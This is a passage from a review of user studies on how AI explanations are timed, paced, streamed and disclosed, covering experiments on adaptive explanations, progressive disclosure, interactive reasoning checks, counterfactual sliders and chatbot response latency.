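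All three kinds of explanation raised self-rated understanding compared with no explanation, by 1.11 points on a seven-point scale for the written version, 1.03 for the structured one and 0.83 for the adaptive one. The differences among the three were not significant. Hiding explanations until they seemed necessary therefore did little to reduce users' *feeling* of understanding, although a small reduction could easily go undetected in a study of 44 people.

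Users were 0.43 points less satisfied with the AI's recommendations in the adaptive version than when the same structured explanation was always on. They also accepted fewer recommendations, by about six percentage points. In interviews, 30 of the 44 users complained about the extra effort, such as having to press another button, though 15 found the adaptive version quick and easy. The disadvantage may be specific to this setting. The always-on explanation had only four short items, so hiding it removed little clutter. Users might have welcomed the adaptive version more if it had hidden a full page of text.

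An adaptive display also depends on the accuracy of its trigger. Wang and colleagues had three people judge how likely the recommendations in 27 videos were to be correct, and the AI's confidence score correlated with their judgements at 0.56. That correlation is respectable, but the system will still sometimes be confident in a poor recommendation and hide the explanation when a user most needs a warning.

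Leaving the choice to users avoids this problem, but in two experiments by Kokje and colleagues, users usually didn't ask for the AI's help. In one, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer. They did so in 27% of trials, and then tended to follow it. In the other, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could ask for the AI's score for how similar the two faces were, the closest thing in these experiments to an explanation. They asked in only 13% of trials. After asking, they agreed with the AI less, and they did worse than usual when the AI was right.

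People probably asked for the similarity score when they already doubted the AI, as Kokje and colleagues suggest. These trials therefore differed from the others from the start, and they don't show that the score misled people. The fair comparison is between the on-demand and always-on versions across all trials, and the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between them for either the AI's answer or the score.

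Surprise may also be a useful trigger for explanations. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* describes a dating-site experiment in which users who got the promised number of matches felt little need to know how the site worked, while those who got fewer wanted detailed reasons. This fits the student task, where people spent longer on the AI's suggestion when it contradicted them.

A designer can also show part of the explanation and leave the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, one in which 264 people found shortest paths through a network and one in which 210 people corrected short texts. Every participant got a suggested solution with either no explanation, a full explanation or a partial explanation. The partial explanations reduced overreliance. In both tasks people could check an answer themselves, much as they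 could with the meal photos but not with the student records.

### Why trust ratings cannot replace a test

Much of the case for explaining early is based on trust, which can rise without any gain in understanding. In the Michigan simulator, a warning seven seconds ahead made passengers less likely to be startled. They could find that reassuring and still not know how the car chooses between slowing down and changing lanes. The car also never made a bad decision, so trusting it more could not lead passengers into a mistake.

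When researchers measured both trust and behaviour, the two were only loosely related. In Spillner and colleagues' 2026 experiment, reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so differences in trust accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. In the meal experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it picked the wrong ingredient, and less likely to find the right one. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users looked at the explanations and valued them, but their acceptance of the AI's advice and their confidence in their decisions did not change significantly.

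Confidence is also a poor measure of understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 people read answers from a language model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

None of these timing experiments reports the standard objective test, in which users predict the AI's output for a new case. Wang and colleagues only asked people to rate the statement "I can predict how the AI model will behave". They could have tested this directly by hiding the next recommendation and asking people to guess it.

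The meal, student and face-matching experiments do have objective measures, but only of users' decisions. Someone may reject a wrong suggestion because they know a lot about carbohydrates or faces, while knowing nothing about the model. These measures are enough if the aim is to reduce mistakes on the task, but they don't show whether users have learned anything about the AI that they could apply to a different case. To test that in a driving simulator, researchers would have to stop the car before a new obstacle and ask the passenger what the car was going to do.

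## Experiments on explanations delivered in steps or at the user's pace

Written reasoning is easier to test than a car's behaviour because people can check it step by step and say where it goes wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates do this with solutions to school maths problems. Each of the 125 students in the analysis saw ten solutions in one of four formats. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, typed the number of the faulty step.

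### Four ways to show the same steps

The plain-text format showed the question, the steps in order and the final answer. The interactive text was also prose but showed one step at a time, with forward and back buttons. The pseudo-code wrote each step as a line of a simple program, which students could run line by line while a side panel showed the updated values. The graph drew each quantity as a box and linked the boxes with operations, and students could also step through it.

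One of the problems asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. Suppose the solution reads as follows (the steps are invented):

1. Width: 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. Length: 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
3. Width in feet: 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
4. Length in feet: 120 ÷ 10 = 12.
5. Area: 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

A student with plain text sees all five lines at once. The last line is correct arithmetic, so she has to look for the mistake further up. A student with interactive text sees only the first step, checks it against the question and presses the forward button. At the fourth step she may notice that the solution divides by 10, although a foot has 12 inches. She then marks the solution as incorrect and types "4". If she has forgotten where the 120 came from, she can go back two steps to check. In the graph, the same mistake is in the link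 between "120 inches" and "12 feet".

| | Plain text | Interactive text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict on the solution | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step correctly named | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

Students with any of the three interactive formats did significantly better than those with plain text, both at judging solutions and at naming the faulty step. Students with the graph judged about 8.6 of the ten solutions correctly, compared with 7.4 for those with plain text. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in how accurately students judged the solutions.

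The time savings are much less certain. The largest was about seven seconds, while times within each format had a standard deviation of around 40 seconds. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for verdicts, faulty steps and times, which is probably a copying mistake in at least two of the three places.

A bigger problem with the verdict scores is that nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked everything "incorrect" without reading it would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. A format that merely made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how often students mark correct solutions "incorrect".

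Zhou and colleagues defend the imbalance by saying they wanted to cover nine types of error and that 18 questions would have tired the students. But they could have kept to ten questions by giving each student five wrong solutions and rotating the types of error between students.

Naming the faulty step is a better test, because a student who merely suspects an error still doesn't know which step to pick. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random pick would be right between 14% and 25% of the time. The gap of 19 percentage points between the graph and plain text is therefore good evidence that the graph helped people locate errors. However, these were errors in arithmetic that undergraduates could check themselves, which is easier than supervising an AI on a task they could not do.

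### What came along with the buttons

The experiment cannot show that people find more errors when they can go through an explanation at their own pace, because the three interactive formats had other advantages that the plain-text format lacked. They kept the question in view in a separate panel, with a short summary of its key numbers below it. They also gave each quantity its own colour, which stayed the same in the question, the summary and the steps.

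Any of these additions could have helped on its own, as highlighting did in the research on lessons. With a summary of the numbers, the student also doesn't have to search the question each time she needs the tile size.

The fairest comparison for pace is between plain and interactive text, since both are prose. Interactive text had the smallest advantage of the three, and for verdicts that advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047). Interactive text also added the panel, the summary and the colours along with the buttons, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of pace.

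Pseudo-code was the only interactive format that didn't show the explanation one step at a time, yet its users did about as well as those with interactive text. This is another reason to doubt that hiding the later steps helps much, although the code could have had some separate benefit that made up for showing everything at once.

Students also rated the features. Seeing one step at a time was rated neutral or positive by 97% of students with the graph, 82% with interactive text and 57% with pseudo-code. For the panels, summaries and colours, the share was between 69% and 85%. These figures combine neutral and positive answers, and students who had never used the format without a feature could only guess how much it had helped them.

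The plain-text group also set its own pace, since nobody had a time limit. Removing the colours and summaries from the interactive formats would therefore leave a comparison between two versions of user-set pace, one with buttons and one without. Zhou and colleagues logged every button press but do not report whether students who went back more often found more errors.

Designs for teaching with AI also combine pacing with other features, which makes the effect of pacing hard to isolate. *Agentic Education* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes a programming course whose AI instructor pauses between steps so that learners don't get too much text at once. In a pilot, 27 people rated their own abilities higher in all ten skill areas, but the course also adapted the instructor's tone and the amount of help it gave.

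### Where progressive disclosure came from

Zhou and colleagues cite Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) for the idea that revealing information gradually reduces cognitive load. Interface designers had long used progressive disclosure to hide advanced controls from beginners. Springer and Whittaker proposed using it to explain AI systems after two studies, neither of which tested the full design.

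Springer and Whittaker built a web page called the E-meter, which estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its contribution, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Springer and Whittaker call this word-by-word feedback "incremental", but the gauge also moved as people typed. The two versions therefore differed mainly in how much detail they showed, and hardly at all in timing.

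In the first study, 74 people saw animations of both versions before using them. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate (average rating 4.57 against 4.24). Many liked being able to see what the system was doing, and one participant felt more confident "in knowing exactly how it comes up with its answers".

Each person then used both versions to write about an emotional experience. In future, 37 would choose the coloured words and 37 the gauge alone. Their trust in the two versions did not differ significantly.

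Some people found the colours distracting, and 13 gave this as a reason for preferring the gauge. However, average NASA-TLX scores were almost identical for the two versions. The colours may have distracted too few people to affect the average, or the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough to detect brief interruptions.

Others had noticed mistakes. One participant's most negative thought was about the word "isolated", which the system had marked as unimportant. The gauge hid such errors, and some people overestimated it. About a quarter of those who preferred it said that it took the whole context into account, but both versions used the same model, which only added up the weights of individual words.

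The change of opinion may therefore count in favour of the coloured words. The E-meter was not very accurate, with an expected average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and the colours let people see some of the reasons. Anyone who liked the system less after noticing its real faults had learned something about it. The study had no objective test of understanding, so we cannot tell how many users learned this way, but a preference for the gauge does not show that people understood it better.

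In the second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed 12 students and analysed ten of the interviews. Half the students saw the colours while typing. The others saw only the gauge until they had finished, and could then press a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" This changed the timing and gave users some control, but the groups were tiny, and the paper doesn't compare how well they understood the system.

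The interviews are more useful for showing how people reason about an explanation. Several students were puzzled that the word "I" counted as slightly negative, although research links its frequent use to low mood. Some expected the gauge to show the ratio of positive to negative words, and were confused when a text with mostly green words got a negative rating. One of them eventually realized that a single word like "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones.

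Another student tried to press the button a second time, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". This gave Springer and Whittaker the idea of a layered explanation. The E-meter would start with the gauge alone. The first press would add a sentence saying that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of words, and the second would highlight the few words that mattered most. Further presses would show the remaining words and information about the model and its data.

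The proposal is sensible for people who keep asking for more explanation. But Springer and Whittaker also suggest that users may benefit when simple early feedback hides possible errors, which is a questionable aim. The loan applicant who read one reason and stopped was satisfied with a false rule. If the first layer makes a system look more reliable than it is, users have less reason to open the second.

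### Detail and disclosure, varied separately

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested explanations of the data used to train an AI system with 32 people. They independently varied whether the explanation was a summary or detailed, and whether it appeared all at once or through progressive disclosure.

More detail raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding. It also raised cognitive load, but people still preferred more detail. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, though it made people feel they had learned more. A companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), adds that progressive disclosure made no meaningful difference to trust or perceived understanding.

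Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, gives a more favorable account. It states that people who got the detailed explanation in steps reported about as little load as those who got a summary, and that detail in steps was the best of the four combinations. It also states that users preferred summaries. Both claims conflict with the published abstract, and the companion paper agrees with the abstract, so the published account is more reliable.

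The page does describe the set-up, in which people assessed a real-estate recommendation tool. It also quotes a participant who received the detailed explanation in steps and felt that it was "letting me go at my own pace". Progressive disclosure can evidently feel like control over pace, even if it doesn't reduce effort on average.

A sample of 32 people is too small to settle whether progressive disclosure reduces cognitive load. If each person saw only one of the four versions, as the page says, then 16 people got progressive disclosure and 16 did not. With groups that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a very large effect, about one standard deviation. Segmenting lessons reduced cognitive load by 0.23 standard deviations, and Anik and Bunt would have needed about 300 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a reduction that small. Their result is therefore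 evidence against a dramatic benefit, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

People said they preferred detail, which suggests that they saw more than one version. If so, the experiment was more sensitive than this. But small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance, so the benefits of detail may be smaller than they look.

Participants also had little mental load to remove. Even with the detailed explanations, they rated it 3.5 out of 7 on average. Explaining in steps might help more with material that overwhelms people.

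Anik and Bunt measured understanding by having participants write critiques of the system and judging how accurate the critiques were. They call this a limited proxy, because people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same information. They also noticed that people overlooked some parts of the detailed explanations. Progressive disclosure could make this worse, since an unopened section is even easier to miss.

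Shorter explanations are not always easier to read, either. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tested labels that told news readers how AI had been involved in an article. One-line labels led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed labels did not. Interviews suggested that the short labels were ambiguous and left readers wondering what the AI had done. Neither NASA-TLX scores nor pupil size differed with the amount of detail. Readers still said they would ideally like detail on demand, but a vague first layer may take more of their attention than a full one.

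### When interaction brings more information

Interactive explanations often give people more information than fixed ones. Suppose a bank sends a loan applicant a letter saying only that her debts are too high, while its website lets her change her details and see the model's new decision. On the website, she finds that the model would approve her if her debts were lower, or if she had the same debts but had been in her job for two years. If website users then predict the model's decisions better than letter readers, the extra information could fully explain the difference. A fair comparison would include the same results in the letter.

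*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues) points out that many comparisons of static and interactive explanations have this problem. It mentions a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations of student admissions improved both objective and self-reported understanding but took longer to use. Bove and colleagues (2022), whose interactive design did little more than rank and display the relevant features, found higher satisfaction but no gain in objective understanding. The two results would make sense if the gains in understanding came mostly from the extra information.

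To test this, Kölmel and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 64 students in Karlsruhe. The students had half an hour to work out how a model classified cases described by five numbers, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the result. The abstract labels kept students from relying on what they already knew about loans or exams. They could choose a case and press a button to see ten counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the case that would get the opposite result. They could press the button as often as they liked.

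For one group, the system always generated counterfactuals with the same settings. For another, it changed the settings at random with every press. The third group chose the settings with sliders, which controlled how likely the system was to change a given number and could stop it from changing that number at all. A student could use a slider to ask for ways to change the result without changing B.

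| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User-chosen settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Seconds spent on each case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

The sliders made students about twice as active. Those with sliders averaged 124 on a score that combined the cases they selected with the counterfactuals they generated, compared with 63 for those with fixed settings. But they did not understand the model any better. The test covered which numbers mattered, what the model would decide for new cases (forward simulation) and which change would reverse a decision (counterfactual simulation).

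Students with sliders found the task more mentally demanding and more frustrating than students with fixed settings. Random settings also raised mental demand, even though those students had no control over them, so part of the extra demand with sliders probably came from constant changes in how the explanations were generated. The frustration is easier to attribute to the sliders, because it was significantly higher in that group than in either of the others.

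The students with fixed settings thought they understood the model best, although their test scores were about the same as the other students'. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that this was an illusion of explanatory depth. The sliders may also have made the other students more aware of what they hadn't worked out. Similarly, some people who saw only the E-meter's gauge thought the E-meter had abilities it didn't have.

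The experiment makes a large benefit from control unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain of half a point on the ten-point test. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of sliders, compared with fixed settings, that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better. The model was also simple, and students in every group did well on the test. Sliders might be more useful with a model that people cannot work out from a few dozen examples.

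Everyone could request as many counterfactuals as they wanted, but students with sliders requested more and could rule out features deliberately. This potential advantage in information makes the lack of any improvement more striking.

This experiment varied how much control users had over the content of the explanations. All three groups decided when to request the next set and how long to study it. The results are therefore a reason not to add sliders in the hope that people will learn more. They aren't evidence against a "next" button, which takes far less effort to learn and doesn't change what the explanation contains.

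The times also show why speed is a poor measure of mental effort, although Zhou and colleagues used it as one. Students with sliders were the quickest on each case but reported the most mental demand, while those with random settings took the longest and were the least frustrated.

### How to isolate user-set pace

None of these experiments isolates the effect of letting users set the pace. That would require at least two groups that receive the whole explanation in the same words and order, with breaks in the same places, the same total time and the same chance to go back. Spillner and colleagues did keep the kind of information the same across formats, but they did not vary speed.

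Speech would be the easiest material to use because listeners cannot read ahead. The bank could explain its model by phone, and callers in the first group would press a key when they were ready for the next reason. Each caller in the second group would be paired with one in the first and hear the same recording with the same pauses as their partner. Psychologists call this a yoked control. Both groups would get the same breaks and total time, but only the first could fit the pauses to their own thinking.

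A third group could hear the recording without breaks, followed by a silence as long as all the pauses combined. Because the total time would be equal, comparing this group with the second would show whether the placement of the pauses matters.

All three groups would then predict the model's decisions for new applicants. The model would refuse half of these applicants, so participants couldn't do well by always giving the same answer. Participants would also rate mental demand, time pressure and frustration separately. Segmenting lessons has an effect of about 0.36 standard deviations on transfer. If user-set pace had an effect that large, the experiment would need roughly 120 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Zhou and colleagues had slightly more than that across all four of their groups.

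## Experiments and usage logs on how fast answers arrive

Unlike the step-by-step maths solutions, chatbot answers usually have no "next" button. How fast they arrive depends on two things. The time to first token is the wait between sending a prompt and seeing the first token (a word or part of one) of the answer. The streaming speed is the rate at which the rest of the text appears. A model that reasons for half a minute and then writes quickly has a long time to first token and a fast streaming speed.

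Researchers have studied the two delays using general answers, such as slogans, emails and personal advice, rather than explanations of an AI's decisions. They mostly measured what people thought of the answers or whether people kept chatting. None of the recent studies below tested whether people understood what they had read.

### Who sets the pace of streamed text

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) streamed answers at 25 tokens a second. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so this is about 1,125 words a minute. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. The text therefore appeared almost five times as fast as an average adult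 reads.

Suppose our loan applicant asks the bank's chatbot why the model refused her, and the answer is 300 words long. At 25 tokens a second, the whole answer is on screen after 16 seconds, when she has read about 63 words. She needs another minute to read the rest. Streaming would slow her down only if it fell below about 5 tokens a second.

When text streams quickly and stays on screen, readers can set their own pace once the first word appears, but the system determines how long they wait for it.

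### Waiting for the first word

Tan and colleagues varied only this wait. They had 240 American adults do three tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the participants created something, such as a slogan, and the others gave advice, such as comments on a decision about a new job. Each person had the same wait before every answer began, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and saw only a pulsing cursor in the meantime.

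People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). Ratings of clarity, relevance, trustworthiness and "understanding" did not differ significantly. The "understanding" ratings were about whether the assistant had understood the task, not whether the user had understood the answer.

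These differences are small and appear on two of seven ratings. After a standard correction for testing seven ratings, the thoughtfulness result would barely remain significant (uncorrected p = 0.007) and the usefulness result would not (uncorrected p = 0.028).

Longer waits did not detectably change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied, pasted or started new chats. The type of task made more difference to the number of prompts, which averaged 6.2 for creating and 5.1 for advising. The wait also had no significant effect on any of the six NASA-TLX ratings, including frustration.

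Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. They were wrong, because the researchers' software was holding back text that GPT-4o had already begun to produce. Some people in the 20-second groups suspected a fault, and one wondered "if my internet cut off". Only five people described using the time, for example to reread the instructions. A blank wait therefore seems to have little of the effect designers hope for when they delay advice to give people time to study a case.

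Slower replies can also make a worse impression. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), longer delays lowered people's engagement, their ratings of the agent's competence and their willingness to talk to it again. Of 54 participants, 31 preferred the agents that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds. They could compare fast and slow agents, whereas each person in the GPT-4o experiment experienced only one delay. People may also expect quicker replies in a conversation than from an assistant helping them with a written task.

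Many chatbots now fill the wait with text that looks like the model's thoughts. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested such a display with 234 people who asked a chatbot for help with a bad habit and a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before the advice. In one group the pane expressed emotional support, and in the other it stressed expertise, with sentences such as "I aim to provide the user with expert guidance". A third group saw no pane.

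The supportive pane raised ratings of the chatbot's warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 out of 7 and of its empathy from 46 to 56 out of 100. The expert pane raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72, though "understanding" again meant the chatbot's understanding rather than the user's. Neither pane significantly changed how competent the chatbot seemed or how much people wanted to talk to it again.

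The group without a pane also had no added five-second delay, so part of each effect could come from waiting. But waiting cannot explain why people found the supportive chatbot more emotionally responsive than the expert one, since both had the same delay.

People could not reliably learn from the pane how the chatbot produced its advice, because Cox and colleagues generated the "thoughts" with one prompt and the advice with another, which was the same for all three groups. Yet one participant said the thoughts had confirmed that the chatbot used "what it considered reliable sources". Others expected better advice after reading the pane and were disappointed. A thinking display can evidently make people feel they have seen the system's reasoning when they have read only a statement of good intentions.

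### The speed of the text itself

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, varied how fast text appeared. They asked 297 people to imagine they were writers and request AI continuations of ten prepared texts, five creative and five professional. The continuations were also prepared in advance, and the researchers assigned the speeds at random. People rated each continuation from −2 to 2.

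| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 160 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Approximate tokens per second | 3.6 | 13 | 133 |
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Seems like a human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

People found the medium speed the most comfortable. Many had tried to read along as the text appeared, so the slow version made them wait and the fast one overwhelmed some of them. Ratings of trust and willingness to use the tool did not differ significantly between the three speeds. Two other versions, with letters appearing backwards or in random order, did much worse on every measure.

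Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman expected speed to make no difference to judged quality, but medium-speed text was rated slightly higher than both slow and fast text. The lead over fast text is believable. The lead over slow text is doubtful because it is only 0.06 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if the ratings are independent, as the analysis assumed. With five versions being compared, a difference would normally need to be about twice that many standard errors to count as statistically significant.

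They describe 600 words a minute, the most comfortable speed, as slightly faster than average reading. By Brysbaert's estimate it is two and a half times the average, so the text appeared much faster than most people read.

The paper also cites an older experiment that did test comprehension. Tombaugh and colleagues showed people text on a screen at 15, 30, 120 or 960 characters a second, or very roughly 150, 300, 1,200 and 9,600 words a minute. People understood more at 30 characters a second than at 15 or 960, but not more than at 120. This suggests that almost instant text can reduce comprehension. Many current chatbots produce text at between 120 and 960 characters a second, and the experiment tested no speeds in that range.

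*Streaming, Fast and Slow* (Xiao and Yang, 2025) proposes streaming complex passages more slowly and using the spare computing capacity for other users. The system estimates difficulty either with a readability formula or by having the language model score its own text.

To test the idea, Xiao and Yang showed 200 people prewritten passages in a simulated chat window. The text paused at intervals so that people could ask for a faster or slower speed, until they settled on one. The pair then calculated the satisfaction rate for different schemes, meaning the share of these people who would have received text at least as fast as they liked. Streaming everything at one speed required 13.16 words a second to reach 95%. The adaptive scheme that used the model's own scores required an average of 10.95, or 16.8% less.

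Nobody used or rated the adaptive version, and nobody took a comprehension test. The calculation also assumes that text arriving faster than people read does them no harm, but some people in the writing experiment found fast text uncomfortable. In a first study with 100 people, the researchers excluded anyone who wanted a passage on economics to go faster than a bedtime story, because they took this as a sign of inattention. This removed some evidence that could have counted against their premise.

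A streaming speed of 13.16 words a second, or 790 a minute, was at least as fast as 95% of the preferred speeds. The GPT-4o experiment streamed text faster than that, so its streaming speed would have held up very few participants.

### The same answer, streamed or all at once

People in experiments know that someone is studying them and have to finish the task. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) instead used records from compar:IA, a public website run by the French government. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or call it a tie. The site's designers expected faster answers to have an advantage.

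To save money, the site began storing answers to repeated prompts in March 2026. If a visitor typed a prompt that the same model had answered recently, the software chose at random whether to generate a new answer or replay a stored one. The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same set of prompts. Visitors therefore saw some answers appear gradually and others almost at once, largely by chance.

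Replayed answers, which appeared at once, won 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a new answer. In the main estimate, which uses 1,005 votes and compares answers to the same prompt, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34).

Some texts appeared in both forms, which allowed a comparison with identical wording. Across 265 of them, the average text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when the site replayed it. These figures need not add up to 100% because the texts also competed against other answers. Voters could add labels to explain their choice. When the site replayed a text, they were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect than when the same text streamed.

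People may use such labels to justify a choice they have already made, so we cannot conclude that they checked the facts and found errors. But the result suggests that asking users whether an explanation is complete or correct can be an unreliable way to judge it, since the same words can get quite different ratings.

Part of the penalty for instant replays came from the contrast with a new answer streaming beside them. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and did so for 5.6% of answers when both were new. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower for a replay beside another replay, so instant answers did worse even when nothing was streaming next to them.

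Chen, Zhu and Zheng offer two explanations for the penalty. One is the labour illusion, in which people value a service more when they can see work going into it. The other is that people find gradual text easier to follow and skim a block that appears all at once. Only the second implies that streaming could help people understand an answer. To separate the two, they suggest telling half the readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the penalty came from beliefs about effort, it should shrink for those readers.

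The random draw is strong evidence that the form of delivery caused the losses, but it covers an unusual set of prompts. Only repeated prompts could trigger a replay, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. The ten most common prompts made up 62% of the answers in the draw. People asking their own long questions might react differently, although the penalty also appeared for answers of more than 1,500 characters.

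### Slow answers and follow-up questions

The replays concern text that arrived almost instantly. To study slow answers, Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers streamed normally. The median answer took 20 seconds from request to last word.

Difficult questions get long answers that take longer to write, so comparing fast and slow answers directly would be misleading. The researchers instead measured how slow each answer was compared with others of similar length from the same model. They made a second estimate using only delays from congestion. If a model was slow for other visitors on a given day, it was probably slow for any particular visitor too, whatever that person had asked.

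Slower answers did not win more votes. The congestion-based estimate of the effect of doubling the response time ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. But fewer visitors asked a follow-up question when answers were slower. The average was 23.1%, and doubling the response time lowered it by about 1.3 points. The congestion-based estimate of this drop was similar but much less precise.

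Most of the loss came from very long waits. The researchers sorted conversations into ten equal groups by relative slowness. In the fastest eight groups, with median waits of 10 to 40 seconds, the share of visitors who continued stayed within half a point of that of the very fastest group. In the slowest group, with a median wait of 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue.

The third part of the study analysed 4,378,514 replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. The replies dated from April 2023 to July 2025 and took a median of 6 seconds. Users sent another message after 39.2% of them. When a reply took roughly 2.7 times as long as similar ones, users were 1.3 percentage points less likely to send another message, or 1.8 points in the congestion-based estimate.

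The WildChat evidence is less consistent than these averages suggest. The congestion-based effect came mainly from later replies in a conversation and from older GPT-3.5 models. For first replies and for newer models, we cannot distinguish it from zero. Most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, the opposite of the pattern on compar:IA. The comparison by tenths does not isolate congestion, so the fastest replies may have differed in other ways.

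Users who don't ask a follow-up question may have stopped because the answer was enough. An unasked question could matter more when the answer is an explanation. A loan applicant who has read about her debts but not about her time in the job needs to ask again, and she may not bother if she has already waited two minutes. The logs don't show how many of the unasked questions were ones that users still needed answered.

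### Why the laboratory and field results differ

The results seem to conflict on both how people judge slower answers and how they behave. In the GPT-4o experiment, longer waits made answers seem more thoughtful but did not change what people did. On compar:IA, slower answers received no extra votes, and people asked fewer questions when answers were slower.

The judgements may differ because the studies examined different parts of the delay. Tan and colleagues changed the wait before the first word and kept the streaming speed constant, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the total time up to the last word. Also, compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started, so visitors wait equally long for the first words of both. Even if a long initial wait makes an answer seem more thoughtful, the effect would be hard to detect in the votes.

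The difference in behaviour may come mostly from sample size and the range of times studied. With about 80 people per delay, the GPT-4o experiment could reliably detect only a change of at least 1.2 or so prompts per person, about 20% of the average. On compar:IA, doubling the total time reduced follow-up questions by about 5%. For a 300-word answer, increasing the wait from 2 to 20 seconds would double the total time from 18 to 36 seconds. Both totals lie within the range where compar:IA visitors hardly reacted.

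The participants in the experiment were also doing paid tasks that they had to finish, while a visitor to a free website can leave.

Almost instant text made a worse impression both in the writing experiment and on compar:IA, but the effect was much larger on compar:IA. In the writing experiment, fast text scored 0.14 points below medium-speed text for quality. If people had voted for whichever text they would have rated higher, a gap of that size would have moved only about 5 votes in 100, compared with 26 on compar:IA. Seeing the answers side by side on compar:IA probably explains part of this difference. People in the writing experiment also knew they were rating tools that presented text in different ways, which may have made them more careful to judge the text separately from its speed.

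Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow answers down on purpose, though they warn that a fake pause can mislead users about how much reasoning took place. The field results give little reason to try it, since extra time brought no detectable gain in votes and users asked fewer follow-up questions after very long waits. There is a better case for showing stored answers at a readable pace, because people judged the same words more favourably when they streamed. A short comprehension test after each answer could show whether people also understand streamed answers better.

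## How systems record and use earlier exchanges

A follow-up question is often too short to make sense on its own. When our loan applicant types "why?", she could be asking why the model refused her, why her debts count against her or why the limit is 40%. Researchers have designed systems that use a record of earlier exchanges to work out which she means. Most of this work shows what systems can do with such a record, and little of it tests whether users understand more as a result.

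### Storing the plan behind an explanation

Most expert systems of the 1980s produced explanations by filling in templates, which are prewritten sentences with gaps for the details. Paris calls the results "one-shot" explanations in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a project sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA. A user who didn't understand an explanation could not get another version. The systems also kept no record of how they had put the text together, so they could not answer questions about it.

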